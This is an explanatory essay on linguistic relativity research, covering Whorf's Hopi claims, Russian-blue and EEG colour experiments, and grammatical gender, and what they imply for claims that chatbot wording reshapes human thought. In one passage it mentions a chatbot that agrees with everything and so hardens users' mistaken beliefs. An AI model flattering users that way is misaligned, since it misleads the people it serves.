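# What linguistic relativity research implies about AI shaping human cognition

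## What does linguistic relativity claim, and how is it applied to AI?

Linguistic relativity is the claim that differences between languages produce some differences in how their speakers perceive, remember or reason. It is widely known as the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguists Edward Sapir (1884–1939) and Benjamin Lee Whorf (1897–1941), although neither man put it forward as a hypothesis. Harry Hoijer, another of Sapir's students, coined the name. The same name is often used for linguistic determinism, the much stronger claim that a language fixes which thoughts its speakers can have. Few linguists now defend determinism. The weaker claim has experimental support in several areas, though the effects are generally modest and researchers still disagree about what causes them.

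Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have also applied linguistic relativity to AI. Hundreds of millions of people now read text produced by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. The argument is that if words shape thought, a machine that supplies the words will shape thought too. Whether that follows depends on which version of linguistic relativity is meant, and on whether the phrases a chatbot uses most often are comparable to a native language.

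### Sapir, Whorf and the Hopi

The idea that each language carries its own view of the world goes back at least to 1820, when the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote in those terms. Sapir came to it gradually. In his 1921 book *Language* he treated language as a product of culture, but by 1929, according to *The immediate sources of the ‘Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis’*, he saw it as a sort of template around which the rest of a culture takes shape. In his best-known passage, he wrote that people are "very much at the mercy" of their society's language, whose habits "predispose certain choices of interpretation". The first phrase implies a much stronger influence than the second, and readers have differed ever since over which to follow.

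Whorf's first evidence came from his job in fire prevention at an insurance company, where he worked through many hundreds of reports on how fires had started (Whorf, 1941, *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*). Workers took great care around "gasoline drums" but smoked and tossed cigarette stubs around "empty gasoline drums", although the empty drums held explosive vapour and were perhaps more dangerous. At a wood distillation plant, nobody kept flames away from an insulating material that the staff called "spun limestone". Acetic acid fumes had turned part of it into calcium acetate, which gives off flammable acetone when heated, so the material burned vigorously.

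These are good stories but weak evidence. The psychologist Eric Lenneberg objected that Whorf had not shown that the word caused the smoking, and Steven Pinker later blamed a failure of human insight rather than language. A worker who sees no liquid in a drum may well think it harmless whatever it is called. To test his reading, Whorf would have needed a second plant where the same drums had another name, which he didn't have. These cases also concern English words that other English words could have replaced. Whorf used them to introduce a broader claim, because he suspected that grammar exerted "a much more far-reaching compulsion".

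Whorf's main case was Hopi, a language of northeastern Arizona. He argued that English speakers count days as they count men, although ten days, unlike ten men, can never be present at once. This habit, he thought, leads them to picture time as a row of identical units, "like a row of bottles". By his account, Hopi speakers count days only by their order, so they say that visitors left after the tenth day, not that they stayed ten days. He described the Hopi words for summer and morning as a kind of adverb rather than nouns, and said that Hopi verbs have no tense but mark whether the speaker reports an event, expects it or states a general truth. Whorf connected these features with Hopi customs of elaborate preparation and repetition, because if each day is the same visitor returning, work done on one visit carries over to the next. He connected the European picture of time with calendars,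 bookkeeping and hourly wages. In *Science and Linguistics*, Whorf (1940) even wrote that Hopi "may be called a timeless language".

Popular writers shortened Whorf's claim to "the Hopi have no concept of time". Gipper, in *Is There a Linguistic Relativity Principle?*, re-analysed the case using new material from fieldwork on the reservation and corrected some of Whorf's statements. His student Ekkehart Malotki did four years of research among the Hopi and in 1983 published *Hopi Time*, which covers hundreds of Hopi words and constructions for time in some 600 pages. The book opens with a Hopi sentence in which someone wakes a girl early the following day, at the hour when people pray to the sun. Malotki documented a verb ending, *-ni*, that marks the future, a word, *ep*, that means both "there" and "then", and compounds that speakers use to count the days of a ceremony. Whorf had spent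 less time on the reservation and had much less material, most of it from one speaker, Ernest Naquayouma, who was living in Manhattan.

Malotki was largely right about the Hopi language, though some linguists still analyse it as tenseless and take *-ni* to mark what has not yet become real. Whorf's defenders point out that he never thought the Hopi unable to deal with time. This is fair, since his 1941 essay lists Hopi forms for saying that one event came later than another. But even a correct grammar would not have proved his argument, because he inferred Hopi thought from Hopi speech and ceremony and had no separate measure of how anyone was thinking. Malotki's refutation therefore removed Whorf's main example without settling the general claim, which psychologists had already begun to test by other means. In the 1950s, Lenneberg and Roger Brown had recast it as a testable hypothesis and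 looked for differences in colour perception between speakers whose languages classify colours differently. Whorf was more careful than his reputation suggests, and wrote that there are "connections but not correlations" between culture and language.

### Three versions, and what each predicts

Casasanto points out in *Linguistic relativity*, a 2016 handbook chapter, that Whorf never stated a single hypothesis, and he can be quoted on several sides. In 1940, Whorf wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages," and that we do so under an agreement whose terms are "absolutely obligatory". Yet in a 1941 essay he granted that people probably perceive space in much the same form whatever language they speak. To make progress, researchers have had to separate claims that he ran together.

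Determinism predicts that if a language had no means of expressing duration, its speakers could not judge which of two events had lasted longer, however much time or encouragement an experimenter gave them. Showing that they were slow or clumsy at the task would not be enough to support it. Determinism is therefore easy to refute, since it takes only a few such speakers who manage the task. It is also hard to reconcile with ordinary facts about translation and language learning. The philosopher Max Black made the point about translation in 1959, and Whorf's essays illustrate it, because he explained the supposedly alien Hopi view of time to his readers in English. *Language-Thought Processes* (Khalidi, 2023) describes a wide consensus that language makes some thoughts likelier or easier to reach but neither compels nor forbids them.

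A second version concerns the lasting effects of a native language. English speakers mostly talk about duration as length ("a long night"), while Greek speakers more often talk about it as size or amount ("a big night"). If years of such talk build a habit of mind, the habit should show even when people aren't using words. Casasanto describes a test he and his colleagues ran, in which people watched a line grow across a screen, or a container gradually fill, and then clicked a mouse to reproduce how long the display had lasted. As predicted, longer lines increased English speakers' estimates of time, and fuller containers increased Greek speakers' estimates. The experimenters paired each of nine durations, from one to five seconds, with each of nine lengths, so length gave no clue to duration. Silently labelling the slow displays "long" would, if anything, have weakened the effect. Such a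 habit should also survive verbal interference, a second task that occupies a person's inner speech.

The third version, which the psychologist Dan Slobin called "thinking for speaking", is that while people are putting an experience into words, aloud or silently, they pick out whatever their language makes easy to express. English verbs of motion tend to name the manner (*run*, *roll*), whereas Korean speakers often leave manner out. Slobin's student Kyung-ju Oh asked speakers of both languages to describe videos of people strolling out of buildings or trudging along paths, and later gave them a surprise memory test. The English speakers remembered more about manner, but no more about the path people took or incidental details such as the colour of a shirt. If silent description produced that difference, it should vanish when people cannot talk to themselves. Casasanto notes that in later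 experiments by John Trueswell and Anna Papafragou, language-specific differences in how people represented events disappeared when people did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a non-verbal one. Verbal interference also disrupts the best-known result on colour, the ease with which Russian speakers tell light from dark blue.

The difference between lasting and momentary effects matters in practice for chatbots. Using a word can have a momentary effect within seconds, so a single conversation with a model might be enough to produce one, but it should fade once the person goes back to thinking in other words. Lasting effects would be more worrying, and they seem to need practice. One of the studies that Khalidi cites found that grammatical gender reliably affected how Spanish and French speakers classify objects only from about the age of seven, years after they had learned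 to speak. Only experiments can show how little practice an adult might need.

All three versions have to claim more than that language can inform, persuade or console, which nobody doubts. Khalidi takes this point from the psychologists Paul Bloom and Frank Keil. When a chatbot tells a driver that a bridge has closed and the driver takes another road, language has changed the driver's thinking, but explaining this doesn't require Whorf's ideas. Relativity is interesting only if words affect thought in some way beyond the information they convey.

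### A language and a choice of words

English speakers can hardly make a statement without marking tense on a verb. They learned to do this as small children, and everyone around them does it too. Whorf thought such patterns were powerful because speakers never meet an exception and so do not notice them. In the 1941 essay he explicitly distinguished this influence from that of "catchwords, slogans, and rallying cries". He thought language's "constant ways of arranging data" mattered more.

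When an English speaker asks a chatbot a question in English, the answer uses the same tenses and plurals the user has known since childhood. The model chooses among wordings that English already offers. It may write "delve into" where a colleague might have written "look at", or describe a job change as a risk when it could equally be called an opportunity. The user already knows the alternatives, may prefer them, and will probably hear some of them from other people the same day. Experiments on Greek and English speakers give no direct reason to expect the model's phrasing to change how this person thinks.

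The effects of differences between languages are easily confused with the effects of wording within one language. *How LLMs Reshape Our Thoughts*, an article in the newsletter The AI Pulse, presents the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis as a claim about the "verbal arrangements we choose to use within our language". It first compares two sample outputs, one worded with *would* and the other asking the reader to imagine what a dream workday *could* look like. The second wording may well help people imagine more freely, but that would be a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by how information is worded. Psychologists have studied framing effects for decades without comparing any languages.

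Khalidi would draw the line less firmly, because he sees no principled difference between an expert's extra words and those of a foreign language. Surfers in southern California use "hollow" and "flat" for particular kinds of wave, and the psychologists Earl Hunt and Franca Agnoli suggested that having such a word spares short-term memory, because the concept is stored in long-term memory under a convenient label. Wine experts and physicists also classify things with words that novices lack. Khalidi observes that the boundary between a language and a dialect is no firmer. The case of the Russian blues supports his point, since the relevant difference there is a pair of colour words, not grammar.

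The objection is a good one. A word's effect on thought probably depends less on whether it comes from another language than on whether it draws a distinction the person did not have before, and how often the person then uses it. Khalidi's own example is a child who learns what *climate* and *global warming* mean and for years afterwards thinks differently about leaving the lights on. A chatbot can teach a concept like that, as a teacher or a book can. But "delve" replaces a familiar verb without drawing a new distinction, so it is unlikely to change how people think.

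Relativity research would apply more directly to users for whom a chatbot supplies something closer to a whole language, such as a child who learns to speak partly with a voice assistant or an office worker who switches to English because the model handles it better. Separate studies test whether the language of the prompt changes the model's answers. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports inconsistent results on this question, which concerns the model rather than its users.

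### Who says that AI language changes thought

Claims of this kind are now common, and they vary in how much they rely on Whorf. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Ada Palmer, a historian, do not mention him. Their essay argues that models learn mostly from written and scripted language, that people will pick up the models' patterns, and that this will affect "how we think about ourselves and what goes on around us". The Guardian published it in April 2026 as *AI learns language from skewed sources*, with a headline that went on to say that this could change how humans "speak – and think". In July, Schneier posted the same argument on his site, Schneier on Security, under the title *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, which does not mention thinking.

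Schneier and Palmer offer no data of their own on thought, and the evidence they cite doesn't cover it either. They mention a 2022 study of speech, in which children from homes with voice assistants became curt with other people, and a University of Coruña study of machine text, which found a narrower vocabulary and range of sentence lengths. Two of their better points are not really about the influence of words. A chatbot that agrees with everything may well harden a user's mistaken beliefs, but through its agreement rather than its wording. And students who hand over their essays may never find out what they think, because they have skipped the work of writing. That worry doesn't seem to me to depend on any theory of vocabulary, since it would hold even if the model wrote exactly as the students do.

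In *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis in the Era of Algorithmic Mediation*, Marcos argues that communication through AI works as "a digital extension of the Whorfian lens", that the systems provide a "statistical average" of thought, and that the result may be "cognitive flattening". The review is a narrative synthesis with no new data. To support its central claim, that AI-mediated communication affects thinking patterns and critical reasoning, Marcos cites Vygotsky (1978), Bruner (1990) and Harari (2018). All three works predate ChatGPT, so none can have measured its users. Marcos also reasons that chatbots may reshape how people talk, and that this fits linguistic relativity because changes in language may influence thought, but that influence is what needs evidence.

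*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025), a broader paper by an independent researcher, warns of "cognitive standardization" and describes language, "as a vehicle of thought", becoming uniform under the influence of AI. It is also a literature review without new data, but it covers some studies that measured writing or thinking. One found that Indian participants' writing drifted towards Western styles when they used a model's suggestions. Another measured critical thinking in 666 participants and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower (a correlation of −0.68), though weaker critical thinkers may simply use AI more. The proposed explanation is that people hand mental work over to the machine, which doesn't involve vocabulary.

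*Who Speaks Here?*, an essay in The Common Reader, puts the claim more flatly, saying that these technologies will "condition the way we conceive of the world around us. They already have." The essay goes back to George Orwell's 1946 complaint that stale, imitative English damages people's ability to think. Orwell is a more fitting precedent than Whorf because he was worried about wording within a single language. A USC Dornsife news item, *AI is changing more than your writing*, also tells readers that AI "may be shaping your worldview." Its basis is an opinion piece by Sourati and colleagues about the loss of variety in how people write and reason.

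### The argument in four steps

Put together, these writers share an argument that few of them set out in full. It has four steps, and each could fail separately.

1. Models have distinctive words and framings, which they produce more often than people do.
2. Users adopt those words and framings in their own speech and writing.
3. The adopted words change how users think, and not only how they talk.
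4. The change is large enough, and lasts long enough, to matter outside a laboratory.

The first two steps are about text and speech, and researchers can study them largely by counting words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) has data on both steps, from podcasts and an experiment. Relativity research has little to add here. People have always borrowed one another's expressions, and someone can start saying "meticulous" more often without becoming more meticulous.

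Researchers following Whorf study the third step, which requires a different kind of evidence. An experimenter would need to measure memory, perception, sorting or judgement without having participants produce more text. Otherwise, the same change in phrasing would be counted as a change in both language and thought. The experimenter would also need a comparison group that received the same information in other words, to rule out the ordinary persuasion that Bloom and Keil had in mind. Verbal interference could then help to show whether an effect depends on silently using the words.

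How large the effect must be in the fourth step depends on the task. If a new colour word let people tell two blues apart a fraction of a second faster, it would hardly matter, even with a hundred million users. But a slight shift in how people judge a medical risk or a political proposal could add up if the models shifted everyone's judgment in the same direction and the shift outlasted the conversation.

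A model's wording could also affect readers' judgment without the second step, in which they adopt that wording themselves. For example, a reader may judge a proposal differently because a model called it a risk, even if the reader never uses the word afterwards. Evidence for this effect would have to come from research on framing, not from comparisons between languages.

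## Does having a word for a colour change how people see it?

Researchers have tried hardest to detect an effect of words on perception in studies of colour. They have fairly good evidence that people remember colours better, and sometimes tell them apart faster, when their language gives the colours different names. The evidence that people see the colours differently was never as strong, and attempts in 2020 and 2026 to repeat the two best-known experiments have weakened it.

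### Why colour became the test case

Visible light forms a continuous range, and languages divide it in different places. An experimenter can choose two shades that have different names in one language but share a name in another, then show them to speakers of both. If the two groups respond differently, the shades alone can't fully explain the difference.

At first, colour seemed to count against Whorf. In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay compared colour words in 20 languages and found them far from arbitrary. They proposed that languages have between two and eleven basic colour categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order. Kay later argued that these categories rest on the biology of human vision, according to *Colour Categorization and its Effect on Perception* (Štěpánková and Urbánek, 2021). On that view, people whose language has one word for green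 and blue see the same two colours as everyone else.

Fieldwork on smaller languages reopened the question. In one test, people look briefly at a colour and shortly afterwards pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better when one of the pair is green and the other blue than when both are green. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the pair crosses a boundary between their own colour words, but gain nothing when it crosses only an English one. Researchers who tested speakers of Himba, a language of northern Namibia with five colour terms, concluded that they organise colour differently even from Berinmo speakers, whose categories are broadly similar (*Language and Color Perception* gives a short account).

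Steven Pinker was unimpressed by experiments of this sort. He argued that people who have to remember a colour can store both an image and a name, and that two fallible memories are better than one. He also found it unsurprising that people asked which two of three chips belong together choose the two with the same name, since they have no better basis for choosing. An experiment from 1984 supports him. English speakers judged greens and blues to be further apart than speakers of Tarahumara, a Mexican language with a single word for both, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters changed the procedure so that naming no longer helped.

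Anyone hoping to answer Pinker needed a task with a correct answer and nothing to remember.

### The Russian blues

Russian has no everyday word that covers all blues, so speakers must call a blue thing either *goluboy* (light blue) or *siniy* (dark blue). They learn both words early. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) used this distinction to test 26 Russian and 24 English speakers in the Boston area.

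Each participant saw three blue squares, one above and two below, and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares matched the upper one. All three stayed on the screen until the person answered. The squares came from a series of 20 blues ranging from light to dark. The wrong answer was two steps from the right one in the harder trials and four steps in the easier ones. Afterwards, participants sorted all 20 blues to show where they placed the boundary, with Russian speakers using *goluboy* and *siniy* and English speakers using light and dark blue. The two groups put the boundary in almost the same place. English speakers can therefore make the distinction, although they don't have to make it when they name a colour in English.

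The participants did the task three times: once with nothing else to do, once while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and once while holding in mind a grid with four blackened squares. Rehearsing the number provided verbal interference, and remembering the grid controlled for the general strain of doing two things at once. The experimenters had checked beforehand that people remembered the digits and the grids about equally well.

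After exclusions, 21 people remained in each group. The table gives their average response times in the harder trials, in milliseconds.

| Second task | Russian speakers, different categories | Russian speakers, same category | English speakers, different categories | English speakers, same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

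With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when one blue was *goluboy* and the other *siniy* than when both blues fell in the same category. This is an example of categorical perception, in which people tell two stimuli apart faster or better when they fall in different categories, even though the physical distance between them is the same. The advantage remained during the grid task but disappeared during the digit task, with a slight trend in the other direction. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any block, and Russian speakers showed none in the easier trials.

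Winawer and colleagues reasoned that if years of speaking Russian had permanently made the visual system more sensitive around this boundary, rehearsing a number should not have reduced that sensitivity. They concluded that words influence the decision as a person makes it. They could not tell whether words feed back into the early processing of the image or affect a later stage, when the person settles on an answer. The result looks like one of Slobin's momentary effects, described in the previous section, rather than a lasting habit of mind.

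The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The most direct comparison tested whether the digits changed the advantage by different amounts in the two language groups. It gave a p-value of 0.036, so if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least that large about one time in 28. In the block with no second task, Russian speakers also made more mistakes on the trials they answered faster. They got 93% of the hard same-category trials right but only 87% of those that crossed the boundary. Winawer and colleagues argued from further analyses that haste could not explain the pattern of response times. They may be right, but we would normally expect people who see a difference more clearly to make fewer errors.

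### A second look at the same blues

In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (2020), Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes proposed an explanation based on brightness rather than words. A small step in brightness is harder to notice between two dark colours on a light background than between two lighter ones, so dark pairs take longer to tell apart. The original experiment had only four trials for each pair of colours, and the analysis averaged dark and light pairs together as "same category". The Russian speakers were also about 150 milliseconds slower overall, and slow responders tend to show larger differences of every kind. Their apparent advantage at the boundary may have come from being particularly slow with dark blues.

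The experimenters first ran the matching task at the University of Aberdeen, with 17 Russian speakers and 18 controls, using 15 of the original blues and 40 trials for each pair. The Russian speakers were 112 milliseconds slower overall, and they were no faster when the blues fell on opposite sides of their boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy*. Most of them came from the Baltic states and had spoken a second language since early childhood, which might have blurred the distinction. The experimenters therefore preregistered a second study in Moscow, with a final sample of 20 people who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. The boundary again made no difference to speed.

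The Russian words did have some effect in Aberdeen, where Russian speakers who were simply sorting the blues switched from one name to the other more sharply than the controls did. But the boundary between the two blues was rather unstable. In Moscow, showing people more light or more dark shades shifted the point at which they changed from *siniy* to *goluboy*, but a similar change did not move the boundary between *goluboy* and green.

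These results show that the effect is fragile, though they don't prove the original was an artefact. The 2007 paper did not report its background colour, and the Aberdeen monitor could not reproduce five of the blues, so an exact repetition was impossible. Winawer's team had mixed easy and hard trials, which may have drawn attention to the two names, while Martinovic and colleagues used only the hard ones. In their comparison case, responses tended to be quicker at the boundary between blue and green, but this was no longer a clear boundary effect once the analysis allowed for differences between colour pairs. Others have reported a category effect for blue and green many times, so the experiment's difficulty in finding one makes it less suited to ruling out an effect among blues.

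The alternative explanation also fits poorly with the effect of rehearsing digits. If general slowness had exaggerated the Russian speakers' difficulty with dark pairs, rehearsing a number should have widened the gap, because it slowed them further. Instead the gap closed, because rehearsal slowed responses to pairs that crossed the boundary by about 160 milliseconds and hardly affected the rest. We would expect this pattern if rehearsal had taken away a verbal aid. With 21 people and so few trials per pair, it could also be noise, and the 2020 experiments had no interference conditions that might have shown whether the effect was real.

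### The left brain and the right

Most people process language mainly in the left half of the brain, which receives the right side of the visual field first. If words sharpen colour differences, they should do so more for things seen on the right. A team led by Aubrey Gilbert tested this in 2006 with a ring of 12 coloured patches, 11 of them identical. People had to say as quickly as possible whether the odd one was on the left or the right. They were faster if the odd patch had a different colour name from the others, such as a blue among greens, but only when it appeared on the right.

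The Psychologist reported that the advantage disappeared when participants did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one. Based on this experiment, which had only 11 participants, the researchers suggested that our view of the world may be "filtered and not filtered through the categories of language", depending on the side.

Later results have been mixed at best. In 2007 another team found the effect on both sides, though more weakly on the left. Martinovic and colleagues list four papers, published between 2011 and 2014, whose authors could not reproduce the restriction to the right. Štěpánková and Urbánek ran a version of the experiment with a far larger group, 106 Czech psychology students, using blues and purples instead of blues and greens. The students responded fastest when the odd patch was on the left. The researchers attribute this to attention, because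 some of the networks that direct it lie mainly in the right half of the brain. The advantage on the left doesn't by itself contradict Gilbert's team, whose claim concerned the gap between different-name and same-name trials, but it does show that something other than language makes people faster on one side in this task.

Even a reliable right-side effect would not have proved that words caused it. Kevin Holmes and Phillip Wolff reported in 2012 that people who learned new categories without names showed the same right-side pattern as people who learned names for them. The left half of the brain may process categories in general, whether or not they have names.

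### A signal from the first fifth of a second

Response times include every step from seeing a colour to pressing a button. To find out whether language affects the early steps, researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can time it to the millisecond. *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception* (Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2009) compared Greek and English speakers. Greek, like Russian, has two basic words for blue, *ghalazio* for light and *ble* for dark.

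Participants watched a stream of coloured shapes and responded only to squares, so colour was irrelevant to the task. Most shapes in a block were circles of one shade, such as light blue, but occasionally a circle appeared in the other shade. A rare change normally makes the voltage at the back of the head slightly more negative between about 150 and 240 milliseconds after the shape appears. Researchers call this the visual mismatch negativity and generally take it as a sign that the brain has registered a change automatically, before the person attends to it. The signal was about equally large for blues and greens in English speakers, but larger for blues in Greek speakers.

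In a companion article, *The Whorfian mind*, Athanasopoulos, Wiggett and colleagues (2009) wrote that language effects may be "literally perceptual" and that speakers of different languages may have "differently structured minds". In a later analysis, they found a weaker effect in Greeks who had lived in Britain for 18 months or more. For years, these findings were the best evidence that vocabulary affects visual perception.

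Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) retested this finding in three experiments, reported in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*. They first repeated the procedure, using the same colours, with 27 Russian students in Smolensk. The mismatch signal was small and no larger for blues than for greens. The Bayes factor was 0.301, meaning the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference between blues and greens as if there was one. When they separated light from dark shades, they found the signal for light blue and light green but not for dark blue or dark green, so it depended on lightness and apparently not on the Russian names.

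The second experiment tested 36 English speakers. English has one basic word for light and dark blue and one for light and dark green, but it separates pink from red and yellow from brown. If names drive the signal, the warm colours should have produced a larger one than the blues and greens, but they didn't. However, the participants did not use the names as planned, which weakens the test. Only 22% called the "red" sample red, while 28% called it pink, and as many people called the "brown" sample green as called it brown.

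The third experiment, with 25 people, avoided borderline colour names by comparing red with green, which are clearly different categories. It varied lightness and saturation separately. When red and green differed only in hue, the evidence favoured no mismatch signal. When they also differed in how strongly their brightness stood out from the background, the signal appeared (a Bayes factor of about 10). Martinovic and colleagues attribute the signal to adaptation, in which visual neurons respond less to a contrast that has just been shown several times in a row. A rare shape with a different contrast would therefore produce a different response, whatever its colour is called.

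This explanation accounts well for the signal but not, by itself, for the difference between the Greek and English groups, who saw the same colours. Martinovic and colleagues attribute that difference to imprecision in the original result. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.273 as a share of variance, or from almost no effect to a large one. An earlier critic had suggested that the English speakers were paying more attention to colour than the Greeks. The experiment is still worth repeating with a large group of Greek speakers, because a Bayes factor of 0.301 from 27 Russians is only moderate evidence.

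Other evidence still supports an early effect. Forder, He and Franklin (2017), in *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception*, tested for one within a single language. They repeatedly showed 33 English speakers a blue-green that some British people call blue and others green, along with a clear blue and a clear green that appeared less often. The steps between the colours were equal in just-noticeable differences, the smallest differences people can detect. From about 100 milliseconds after a colour appeared, the brain response depended on whether the person used the same name for the rarer colour and the blue-green. Everyone saw the same three colours, so contrast can't easily explain a difference that followed each person's naming.

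The direction of cause is less certain. Someone may call a turquoise "blue" because it already looks bluer to them. Forder and colleagues equalised the steps using measurements from other people, so they could not rule this out. They also describe two experiments that addressed unequal stimuli and found only later effects. The effects began at around 230 milliseconds in one experiment, which used the blue-green boundary, and at 350 milliseconds or more in the other, which tested people after they had learned new colour names in the laboratory. Researchers usually associate signals that late with attention and decision-making. Participants in both experiments were attending to colour, which Forder and colleagues think may explain why the effects came later.

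*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* provides another kind of support, from simulation. Artificial neural networks modelled on the brain were given either "Russian" or "English" names for shades of blue. Two blues produced more distinct activity in the Russian networks (an average dissimilarity of 11.9, against 7.9 in the English ones), while two greens differed equally in both. Learning labels can evidently reshape colour representations in networks of this kind. The EEG experiments were meant to test whether it does so in people.

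The dispute extends beyond colour. Casaponsa, García-Guerrero and colleagues (2024), in *Electrophysiological Evidence for a Whorfian Double Dissociation*, used the same mismatch signal to argue that native-language labels influence how people encode objects before paying attention to them. If the signal often reflects low-level visual contrast, conclusions like this one need checking too.

### When the effects appear

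Because the results conflict so often, the conditions under which an effect appears may be more informative than a count of successes and failures. Kapelle and Flecken (2025), in *Perceiving colour through a language lens*, reviewed 72 experimental papers published since 2000. Only 14 of them compared speakers of different languages. The rest mostly tested categories within one language or taught people new ones, so much of what researchers cite in support of Whorf is evidence about categories in general.

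Kapelle and Flecken looked most closely at verbal interference. When people had to remember a colour, occupying their inner speech fairly consistently reduced their advantage in telling apart colours with different names. When all the colours were in view, as with the Russian blues, the results were inconsistent. This makes sense if names mainly help people remember colours they can no longer see. Someone who remembers the word "green" will easily reject a blue but may well confuse two greens.

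Interference also removed the advantage more often when people had to remember the digits or words over several trials, and when they had to respond actively by reading aloud or recalling. These tasks are more demanding, so it is hard to know whether they remove the advantage by blocking words or by using up attention and memory. A spatial control task helps only if it is equally demanding while people are matching colours. Winawer's team checked the difficulty of the digit and grid tasks when people did them without the colour task, which doesn't show whether they were equally demanding during it.

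A category effect that survives interference is just as hard to interpret. It may never have depended on words, or the second task may not have stopped people from using them. If a word appears only briefly before each trial, people may still easily name colours silently. Bilinguals can also switch languages. In one experiment that Kapelle and Flecken describe, people who spoke both Lithuanian, which has two words for blue, and Norwegian, which has one, showed a category effect when the interfering words were Lithuanian but not when they were Norwegian.

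People's expectations also affect the results. Michael Pilling and colleagues found in 2003 that verbal interference removed categorical perception when each block contained only one kind of second task, but not when the kinds were mixed unpredictably. They suggested that people who know their inner speech will be busy give up on naming and rely on their eyes. If so, verbal interference changes people's strategy, and the disappearance of an effect may show only that they had found names useful, not that words had been altering what they saw.

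The studies' samples were small on average, and most of the papers did not report statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect if one exists. A review of published papers also can't count experiments that found nothing and were never published. Kapelle and Flecken did not calculate an average effect, so their review of the 72 papers gives no estimate of how much colour words matter.

### Seeing, deciding and remembering

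The most direct test of whether a word changes sight is to measure the smallest colour difference a person can detect. If having two names sharpened vision, people should detect smaller differences at the boundary between the two colours. Korean has a boundary between *chorok* (green) and *cheongnok* (blue-green) that English lacks. Korean and English speakers had the same detection thresholds there, although Korean speakers did better across the boundary when the differences were large enough to see easily. In a series of experiments, Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner also found no finer discrimination at colour boundaries, even where people responded faster. Martinovic and colleagues describe both results in their review of earlier work.

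The speed advantage seems to depend on how people approach the task. In one of Witzel and Gegenfurtner's experiments, inexperienced participants, who took about 750 to 850 milliseconds to respond, were consistently faster across category boundaries, but a trained group that responded in 500 to 600 milliseconds was not. Quick, practised people may respond directly to the sensory difference, while slower ones have time to notice that one patch is blue and the other green. This would also help explain why the effect appeared among the slow Russian speakers in Boston but not among the faster ones in Aberdeen and Moscow.

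The best-supported conclusion is that colour names can help people decide and remember, but researchers have not shown that they change seeing itself. Some would object that the line between seeing and deciding is artificial. On the label feedback account, activating a word temporarily strengthens the visual features typical of what it names, so a momentary effect could still be perceptual. The interference results fit this account and one in which names affect only the decision equally well, and the equal thresholds do not support the feedback account.

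The Russian blues were a favourable case for finding an effect of language on perception, because Russian speakers must choose between the two words almost every time they mention something blue. Even so, the measured benefit was about an eighth of a second on difficult comparisons, and later experimenters could not find it. The verbs a chatbot uses unusually often draw no new distinction, so they are unlikely to alter perception.

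Colour words more plausibly affect how people remember colours than how they see them. In an experiment that Štěpánková and Urbánek mention, people saw pictures of eyes and later recalled their colour. Russian speakers remembered the eyes as greyer, while English speakers remembered them as bluer. One explanation is category adjustment, in which an uncertain memory drifts towards the typical member of its named category. Similarly, someone who reads an AI-written caption that calls a turquoise car "blue" could later remember the car as bluer, even if the caption didn't change how it looked at the time.

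## Do grammar and spatial terms change how people think?

Whorf expected grammar to influence thought more than single words do. Popular accounts of linguistic relativity often cite three examples. The claim that Spanish speakers find keys more feminine than German speakers do has largely failed retesting. The claim that a future tense makes people save less rests on a correlation that better statistics weaken or remove. People who say "north" where others say "left" do think about space differently, but researchers still disagree about whether language causes the difference.

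### Grammatical gender

Many languages put every noun into a class such as masculine or feminine, even nouns for things that have no sex. The word for a key is feminine in Spanish (*llave*) but masculine in German (*Schlüssel*). Scientific American's *A Way with Words* gives a popular account of a study in which bilingual people described a key in English. German speakers chose words that outside observers judged more masculine, while Spanish speakers chose more feminine ones. Flint and Ivanova note in *Testing a Distributional Account of Grammatical Gender Effects on Semantic Gender Perception* that the researchers never published the full study and that another team failed to replicate it in 2014.

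*Can Quirks of Grammar Affect the Way You Think?* (Phillips and Boroditsky, 2003) reports a related set of experiments that did appear in full. In them, 22 Spanish speakers and 33 German speakers, all fluent in English, saw pairs of pictures. One picture showed a person, such as a ballerina or a king, and the other showed an object or an animal. Participants rated how similar the two were, from 1 to 9. All 14 objects and animals had opposite genders in the two languages, so their appearance alone could not explain opposite ratings from the two groups. Participants gave higher ratings when the grammatical gender of the object or animal matched the person's sex, although the only words they saw were instructions in English.

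In a follow-up, 14 people rated similarity while repeating letters aloud as verbal interference. Matching pairs averaged 3.15 and mismatched pairs 2.98. Phillips and Boroditsky also invented a language, Gumbuzi, with two words for *the*, to separate grammar from culture. Twenty-two English speakers learned, for example, that pans, spoons and ballerinas take *sou*, while pots, forks and kings take *oos*. Once they could sort all 20 pictures without a mistake, they rated similarity as before. Pairs from the same class averaged 4.43 and those from different classes 3.79. Phillips and Boroditsky concluded that the private thoughts of people who speak different languages may differ far more than researchers had assumed.

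The Gumbuzi gap is nearly four times the gap among the German and Spanish speakers in the follow-up. The pictures were different, but it would still be surprising if one session with an invented grammar changed people's idea of a pan more than a lifetime of Spanish had. Perhaps people who have just practised putting pans with ballerinas work out what the experimenter wants when asked how alike the two are.

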